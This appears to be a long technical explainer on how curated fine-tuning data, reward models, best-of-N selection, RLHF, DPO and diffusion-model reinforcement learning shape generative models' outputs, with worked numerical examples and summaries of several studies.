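Most of the gain came from the first 100 pictures. The raters judged only appeal and fit to the prompt, so the results don't show how alike the fine-tuned model's pictures became.

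### Choosing among existing abilities

A hundred pictures are far too few to teach a network to draw. Dai and colleagues hypothesize that the pretrained model could already make beautiful pictures but did so only some of the time, and that fine-tuning restricted it to pictures of that kind. Two of their observations fit this hypothesis. The improvement carried over to sketches and cartoons, although the selection rules came from photography. They also warn that a model may still struggle to draw objects it didn't learn properly in pretraining.

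The example of the careful and hasty writers shows why a model needs so little evidence to choose among abilities it already has. One opening sentence multiplied the odds of the careful writer by four, so ten independent clues of the same strength would multiply them by about a million. If only one in a million of a model's outputs resembled its best writer, ten such clues would raise that to about one in two. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters rather than applying Bayes' rule, so it needs more than ten examples, but the model has far less to learn than it did in pretraining.

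The developer has to stop training before the model fits the examples too closely. A model that could reproduce 2,000 training pictures and nothing else would have the lowest possible loss on them. Dai and colleagues stopped after at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures each, or about 480 passes through the set, although the loss was still falling. Longer training would have made the model worse at other subjects.

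Researchers call the same idea about language models the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which of them to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can call a pretrained model, which doesn't count towards its length. If the abilities are already in the model, a short program should be enough to reach that score.

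Without help, none of three pretrained models scored above 29.6% on grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. Programs this short mostly supply a prompt containing instructions or worked examples. Longer ones contain compressed training examples, and the longest contain changes to the model's parameters. The same methods achieved almost nothing with an untrained network. Their best score with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was 1.1% before pretraining and 67.6% after.

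Selection doesn't explain everything that later training does. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how far a base model could get with a change to its output layer alone. This change made the model's answers safe and inoffensive, but it still did worse on mathematics and truthfulness than a model with full further training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since other methods reached higher scores with shorter programs. But they also found that gaining the last few points can take a much longer program. One 3-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. A shorter one may exist, because no one can prove that a program is the shortest possible. On present evidence, a small set of examples can bring out most of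 what a model can do, but not always all of it.

### Image developers after Emu

Meta kept its 2,000 pictures private. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) at the Russian company Yandex selected a public set of 3,350 from about 10 billion. Automatic filters removed unsafe, small, damaged and duplicate pictures, leaving 300 million. To rank these, the researchers gave an existing image generator a prompt full of words such as "artistic" and "complex" and measured how strongly its network connected each picture with each word. They had scored 1,000 pictures by hand to find which of these measurements best separated good pictures from bad.

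They fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the set. Raters preferred the look of the fine-tuned version 57–69% of the time and its richness of detail 67–81% of the time. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 3,350 highly scored pictures from LAION-Aesthetics, a standard public collection. Raters preferred the look of the Alchemist versions to these 56–60% of the time, so the choice of pictures mattered, not just the extra training. On the largest model, however, raters judged the fine-tuned version to have fewer defects only 41% of the time.

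Developers still use this stage, though often with much more data. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of about 650,000 pictures that met minimum scores for aesthetics, composition and technical quality. *Wan-Image* (2026) reports 13,000 fine-tuning steps with an emphasis on pictures that people or other models had selected. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the purpose much as Dai and colleagues do, as forcing the model to "discard low-quality modes". Its developers also balanced the categories of pictures to preserve variety. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on human judgements of beauty and using it to clean the data.

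Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, take the approach closest to Emu's. They fine-tune on small, hand-picked sets, one for each visual domain, and merge the resulting models. They report that once a set is large enough, its quality matters far more than its size. They also say that many image generators have converged on a narrow range of default looks, and they blame some of this bias on automatic scoring, which may reject a deliberately blurred photograph as a bad one. Krea and ERNIE-Image both follow fine-tuning with training on preferences, which the next section covers.

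### Imitating well-known authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared text by language models with text by 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes. Nearly all the writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing.

The contest covered 50 authors, including Virginia Woolf, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each author, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to retell in the author's voice. Three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. The researchers matched each of the 150 human passages with a chatbot's passage on the same content.

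The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250–650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and trained the copy to turn the summary back into the excerpt. They left the passage used in the contest out of the training data. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human attempts, making 90 pairs in total.

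The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared the passages without knowing which came from a model. The writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 choices, half about which passage was better written and half about which was closer to the author's style. When judging style, they also saw the original passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
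|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passage. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, this equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage, so the ratios make preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, not the 89% that ordinary odds of 8.16 would imply.

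The trained readers clearly rejected the prompted chatbots and clearly preferred the fine-tuned models' style. They preferred the fine-tuned models' quality less strongly, in about 52% to 63% of choices (95% confidence interval). General readers already preferred the prompted chatbots' prose, and fine-tuning widened the margin.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) adds the readers' reasons for their preferences. It analyses the same contest with a smaller group of 131 general readers, so its figures aren't independent confirmation. General readers mostly rewarded prose that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, particular images and sentence rhythm, and they agreed with one another much more often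 than the general readers did. Several writers doubted their own judgement after learning that they had preferred AI passages. One worried about having looked mainly for readability, at the expense of anything newer or more distinctive.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the chatbot's usual style. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For the trained readers, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between being detected as AI and losing the comparison, but close to none of it after fine-tuning. The amount of training text made no visible difference, even though it ranged from about one to eleven million tokens per author, judging by the costs. If the models had been learning each style from nothing, more text should have helped. The result better fits the idea that GPT-4o could already write in many styles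 and only needed to be moved out of its default one.

The contest used passages of 450 words, which are too short to test plot, structure or character development. Every passage retold a well-known author's content in that author's voice, so the writer had to invent neither. The human competitors were skilled imitators rather than the authors themselves, because readers could have recognised the original passages or found them online. A win therefore doesn't mean that a model writes as well as Rushdie, or that it could find a new voice. All three chatbots date from 2024, so newer ones may do better with a prompt alone. Readers may also choose differently if they know that a model wrote the text.

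### Training on the outputs that people pick

The excellent examples can also come from the model itself. The image service Midjourney shows users four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects these chosen pictures, and later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a developer repeats this many times:

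1. The current model, with distribution $p_t$, produces $K$ outputs.
2. A user picks one of them. The chance of picking output $x_k$ is $e^{r(x_k)}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all $K$ outputs, where $r$ measures how much users like an output.
3. The developer trains the next model on the picked outputs only.

If the next model fits the picked outputs perfectly, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

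where the average is over the $K-1$ rivals, drawn from $p_t$. The fraction without the $K$ is the chance that $x$ wins. An output that wins more often than one time in $K$ becomes more common, and any other output becomes rarer or stays the same.

Take the three-answer example, with two answers shown at a time. Suppose that users pick an excellent answer over an ordinary one two times out of three, an ordinary one over a poor one equally often, and an excellent one over a poor one four times out of five. (This corresponds to values of 4, 2 and 1 for $e^r$.) An excellent answer meets another excellent one 10% of the time and wins half of those contests. It meets an ordinary one 60% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. Its overall chance of winning is

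$$0.1\times\tfrac12+0.6\times\tfrac23+0.3\times\tfrac45=0.69$$

Multiplying by $K=2$ gives 1.38, so its share rises from 10% to 13.8%. The same calculation gives 64% for the ordinary answer and 22.2% for the poor one. Further rounds continue the shift:

| Rounds of retraining | Excellent (9) | Ordinary (5) | Poor (2) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.50 |
| 1 | 14% | 64% | 22% | 4.89 |
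| 5 | 39% | 57% | 4% | 6.44 |
| 10 | 79% | 21% | 0.2% | 8.15 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 8.98 |

The developer doesn't need to know the reward, because the data already reflects it through the users' choices. When users choose among very many outputs, the rule simplifies to multiplying each probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescaling. After $t$ rounds, this gives exactly the distribution that training on human preferences aims for, with $\beta = 1/t$ in Tan and colleagues' formula.

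Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the original model's reach. In the example, the first round must raise the average from 1.90 to at least 1.99, and it actually reaches 2.05. The variance in the formula is the spread in how much users like the outputs. Selection needs that spread to work with, and it uses the spread up. Repeated indefinitely, the process drives the variance to zero and leaves only the outputs with the highest reward.

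If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions, so some variety can survive, but exact ties are unlikely in practice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that any item with even a slight advantage eventually dominates. It also covers the case where users' tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Any of several items can then come to dominate.

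Like a quality label, the process can't add outputs that the model never produces. Rare outputs also take many rounds to become common, because each round can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$. If users choose from four pictures, an output that starts at one in a million needs about ten rounds, even if users always pick it when it appears.

### Keeping some real data

Mixing in real data at every round limits the drift. The developer trains on $\lambda$ picked outputs for every real example, and the rule becomes

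$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

where $H(x)$ is the average in the earlier formula. Starting from a perfect imitator of the data, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ stays above its level in the data as long as users like some outputs more than others. They also proved that the KL divergence from the data never exceeds $-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$, provided that $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$. That condition means that picked outputs make up less than one part in $K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter when users choose from four.

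This stability comes with a smaller gain. If picked outputs make up a third of the data in the two-answer contest, the excellent answer's share settles at about 12% and the mean score at 4.70. Without real data, the mean score is nearly 9.

Ferbach and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. In each round the model produced 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed a plane, the model soon produced almost nothing else. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. Some classes are easier to recognise, and over 20 rounds they crowded out the others. When the training data included two real pictures for every picked one, the classes stayed roughly equal and confidence still rose. Picking one in 20 is well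 outside the theorem's conditions, so real data may help more widely than the proof guarantees.

A small set of excellent examples doesn't solve every problem. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that real data only partly restores variety, and proposes alternating between two reward functions that represent users with different tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) points out that malicious users can also work against the reward by picking outputs that other users dislike.

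The theory also assumes that each new model learns its training data perfectly. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of AI-generated pictures in the training data biased their model's output. They think this happened because such pictures are easier to learn than real ones. They therefore trained classifiers to keep AI-generated pictures out of the pretraining data.

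## How does a reward model select and train for better outputs?

The retraining loop in the previous section works only while users keep picking among outputs. A reward model can replace them by learning from a limited number of human comparisons and then scoring any output, including those no person has seen. Developers use the scores to choose among finished outputs or to train the model that generates them.

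### From comparisons to scores

A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Turning such picks into scores requires an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p_i$ and says that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by it, gives

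$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_i$ is the item's score. The users in the previous section followed this rule. They picked the excellent answer over the ordinary one two times out of three, so its score was higher by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard design. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that computes a single number from the network's internal state at the last token. They then train it on pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, to minimise

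$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on a comparison is 0.69 when both answers score the same, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

This loss is again cross-entropy, applied to choices instead of words. If two in three raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 2$, because the model then predicts a 2/3 probability that a rater prefers A. The reward model therefore learns the typical rater's taste, much as a base model learns typical writing. Using it to select outputs or train a model can still produce better writing than is typical, because someone with ordinary taste can pick the best of eight essays without being able to write it.

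A single score also simplifies what people want. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences change during labelling, depend on context and framing, have several dimensions and can be circular. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either output winning in every pair. The model also doesn't account for how strongly a rater prefers the winner. Llama 2's developers added a term that increased the required score gap for stronger preferences, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that they dropped it for Llama 3 because it helped less at scale.

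### A number or a written judgment

Rewards learned from human comparisons replaced cruder ones. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that researchers first trained translation and summarisation models on formulas that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Some models learned to produce the right words in sentences that did not read well. The use of human comparisons came from work on games and robotics in 2017 and reached text summarisation by 2020.

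*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent alternative, the generative reward model, which keeps the language model whole and prompts it to choose between two responses. The prompt contains the user's request, both responses and an instruction to reply "A" or "B". The probability of "A" measures the preference for the first response. To score a single response, the program compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two results, because these models tend to favour a particular position.

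When a generative reward model can answer only "A" or "B", the probability of "A" is $\sigma$ of the difference between its internal scores for the two answers, so training minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss used for a model that scores each response separately. But the generative model reads both responses together, so it doesn't have to give each one a fixed score and could represent a circular preference, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. It can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which earlier research had found to improve accuracy.

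Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, and a generative one on the same comparisons. The scalar model was more accurate on new examples from the same dataset, but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench, a test drawn from other data. They suggest that mapping a response directly to a number makes overfitting easier. They first trained their own generative model to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then trained it on comparisons. Built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than the ordinary scalar model and 5.1 points higher than the ordinary generative one.

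On narrow tasks, a small model trained for the task can still judge better than a general-purpose language model. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a translation scorer from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations of similar quality. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but from Chinese into English it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In a second test, language models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article. Their verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.50 at most, while a model trained on such ratings reached 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than the human raters did (73%), which suggests that the two models rely on similar cues.

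### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which requires no further training. A program draws $N$ outputs for a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose that the reward model scores the three answers correctly as 9, 5 and 2. With $N=8$, the probability that all eight draws miss the excellent answer is $0.9^8$, or 43%. The user therefore gets the excellent answer 57% of the time, and the mean score rises from 4.50 to 7.28.

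| $N$ | Excellent (9) | Ordinary (5) | Poor (2) | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 72% | 9% | 5.49 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 34% | 65% | 0.8% | 6.35 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 57% | 43% | under 0.01% | 7.28 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 8.86 | 2.09 | 2.50 |

The KL divergence in the table has the distribution of selected outputs first and the starting model's second. It is at most

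$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Suppose the model has very many possible outputs and no two have the same score. Let an output's rank $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score lower. Best-of-N makes an output at rank $u$ $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely, and the expression above is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. Researchers long quoted it as the exact divergence, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points to later proofs that it is only an upper bound. In the example, many outputs tie, so the true divergence for $N=8$ is 0.85, below the bound of 1.20.

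Increasing $N$ brings diminishing returns. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, selection with the true reward can raise the mean reward by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Each doubling of $N$ adds less than 0.7 nats to the bound on the KL divergence.

The computation required grows in proportion to $N$. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, measured this on SD-Turbo, an image generator that needs only one step. Choosing the best of 32 pictures raised the average aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.57, but increased the time per final picture from 0.06 to about 2.5 seconds. Developers can avoid this extra computation on every request by fine-tuning the model on the winning outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling. Aminian and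 colleagues note that Llama 2's developers did this.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the policy itself. The starting model $q$ is usually one that developers have already fine-tuned to answer questions. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

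The first term is the mean reward. The second subtracts $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from the starting model. Without this penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring output, which would eliminate variety and exploit any error in the reward model.

The solution has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

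Solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. This is the quality-label formula with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the chance that a rater would call the output good.

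With $\beta=2$, the three multipliers are $e^{4.5}$, $e^{2.5}$ and $e^{1}$, or about 90, 12 and 2.7. The products with the starting probabilities are 9.0, 7.3 and 0.8, and dividing by their total gives the middle row of this table:

| $\beta$ | Excellent (9) | Ordinary (5) | Poor (2) | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 61% | 17% | 5.40 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 5% | 6.96 | 0.64 |
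| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.2% | 8.59 | 1.78 |

The optimal policy has the highest mean of any policy with the same divergence, but best-of-8 comes close. Best-of-8 has a divergence of 0.85 nats and a mean of 7.28. At that divergence, the optimal policy has a $\beta$ of about 1.7 and a mean of 7.34.

### Reaching the optimum

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Soft best-of-N approximates $\pi^*$ without training. It draws $N$ outputs, as before, but then picks one at random, choosing $y_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y_i)/\beta}$. The users in the previous section chose this way, with $\beta=1$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N, and when $\beta$ is very large, it returns a random draw from the starting model.

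As $N$ grows, the result approaches $\pi^*$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and that no faster rate is possible in general. In the example with $\beta=2$, the mean is 6.29 with eight draws and about 6.91 with a hundred, while the optimum is 6.96. The program needs enough draws that at least one is likely to be excellent.

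Policy-gradient training instead moves the model's parameters towards $\pi^*$ in small steps. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it, and the reward can come from any program that returns a number. A typical round goes like this:

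1. The current policy writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The reward model scores each one, and the program subtracts the drift penalty $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$.
3. The program subtracts the average for that prompt, which reduces the noise in the estimate.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make outputs with a positive remainder likelier and those with a negative one less likely.

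If the policy had one adjustable number for each of the three answers, the first adjustments would be proportional to each answer's probability times its reward minus the mean of 4.5. That gives +0.45 for the excellent answer, +0.30 for the ordinary one and −0.75 for the poor one. The ordinary answer gains probability at first because its reward of 5 is above average, then loses it as the policy improves and the average rises. Training stops when all three answers have the same reward after the penalty. With $\beta=2$ that reward is 5.68, and the policy then has the probabilities in the table.

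Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. It turns the formula for $\pi^*$ around:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy's probabilities therefore already contain the rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt. In the example, the excellent answer's probability rises by a factor of 5.26 and the ordinary one's falls to 0.71 of its old value. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, and multiplying by $\beta=2$ recovers the original gap of 4 points. The Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps, so the term with $Z$ cancels, and the loss for a comparison becomes

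$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{q(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{q(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely still.

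### Rewards for images

Diffusion models are harder to train with a reward because the probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a separate action. Each step draws a slightly cleaner picture from a bell-shaped distribution with a known formula, so the program can compute the step's probability exactly. The reward arrives only at the end, and the update credits it to every step.

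"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" compared its method, DDPO, with a form of imitation in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeatedly trained on its own outputs, giving more weight to those with high rewards. With the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO scored higher on all three rewards tested: small file size, large file size and a predicted aesthetic score. To shrink the files, the model learned to drop backgrounds and smooth out what remained, although its training captions probably never mentioned file size. Part of DDPO's advantage may be specific to diffusion models, since the imitation method has to approximate the probability of the whole picture.

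In another test, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The prompts covered 45 animals and three activities. The original model had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reward. The model improved at it because it was also learning from easier prompts. Most of the pictures became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't ask for that style.

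*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) made an early direct comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods used 20,000 pictures per prompt, a KL penalty, and the same reward model, ImageReward, which was trained on human judgments of pictures. The imitation method drew all of its pictures from the original model and weighted each by its reward, while the reinforcement learning method drew new pictures from the current model throughout training.

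The researchers trained on four prompts one at a time, including "Four wolves in the park". Reinforcement learning achieved higher ImageReward scores than imitation, which often produced oversaturated colours. Eight people compared 160 pictures from each method and on average preferred those from reinforcement learning for both quality and fit to the prompt. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning also produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. When the researchers trained one model on 104 prompts together, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and a separate aesthetic score stayed about the same.

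The three-answer example shows why training on a fixed set of pictures limited improvement. A model that perfectly imitates reward-weighted data produces each answer in proportion to its original probability times its reward. This gives 20% excellent, 67% ordinary and 13% poor answers, for a mean of 5.40. More training on the same set can't raise that mean, but a method that keeps drawing samples from the improved policy can keep raising it until the penalty balances the gain.

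Current work on images still uses the same objective. Shin and colleagues found that applying reinforcement learning directly to generators that need only a few steps either achieved little or raised the target score while damaging quality and variety. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second network to choose its starting noise. If a generator always turns the same noise into the same picture, multiplying the probability of each noise pattern by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives exactly the optimal distribution of pictures. On image tasks, the second network matched methods that search for good noise on every request, using between a sixteenth and a two-hundredth of the computation.

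### Is judging easier than producing?

Imitation works well if a developer has excellent answers to every kind of prompt, as the previous section showed, but such answers are hard to get. Training a reward model requires only people who can recognise a better answer, and the reward model can then find the rare excellent answers that the policy already gives. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy one text token by token, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and, as RLHF Book explains, also teaches the model which kinds of response to avoid.

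This doesn't explain why RLHF should outperform DPO, which learns from the same comparisons, including the rejected answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains that a reward model can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own outputs add none. Training a reward model first should therefore, at best, make no difference.

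The paper proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same result under ideal conditions. Any policy defines a reward through the DPO formula, and any reward defines an optimal policy. If the reward models a developer could train correspond one to one to the policies the developer could train, then the reward model that best fits the comparisons corresponds to the policy that best fits them. The proof assumes perfect optimisation. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the proof also assumes that the available policies include the ideal one.

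The researchers then tested real models, using the Pythia family to summarise posts from the internet forum Reddit. They kept the loss, the comparisons and the training settings the same. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged how often the results beat summaries written by people:

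| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after ordinary DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO outperformed ordinary DPO at both sizes without any new human judgments. Online DPO from the starting model took as many steps as one pass of ordinary DPO, so extra training doesn't explain the gap.

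The paper favours the explanation that judging is often easier to learn than producing. A traditional English haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A few comparisons may be enough to teach a model to count syllables, but writing a haiku requires finding words that fit the count and still make sense. A policy trained directly on the comparisons has to find good behaviour among all the policies it could represent, including many that happen to fit those few examples. Learning the simple rule first eliminates most of these policies, leaving only those that do well by it.

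One objection to this argument is that reward models are usually at least as large as the policies they train, so they aren't simpler in the sense of having fewer parameters. The claim has to be that the rule a reward model learns is simple, even if the network isn't. The researchers also tested several other explanations, such as better control of drift from the starting model, and found evidence against each as a complete account. They present their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. If it is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

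### Accurate scores that teach badly

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. For a given set of candidates, best-of-N depends only on the ranking. If a reward model scored the three answers 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 instead of 9, 5 and 2, the ranking would still be correct, and best-of-8 would still return the excellent answer 57% of the time.

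The same scores are almost useless for training. The first adjustments shrink from 0.45, 0.30 and −0.75 to about 0.001, 0.001 and −0.002. Even the optimal policy at $\beta=2$ barely differs from the starting model, with a true mean of 4.51 instead of 6.96.

Policy-gradient training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs that the current policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using the variance of those scores to measure their spread. The time needed to raise either the reward model's score or the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times longer.

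To test the theory, they trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained several new reward models on comparisons between the policy's own outputs, between outputs from a public dataset, or a mixture of both. They also moved the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They normalised all the scores in the same way to make the variances comparable.

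| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Trained on dataset outputs | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as discussed in a later section.

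After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the dataset's outputs correlated with it at −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to make the point. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but Razin and colleagues caution against this. It also enlarges the reward model's mistakes, and in the objective it has the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

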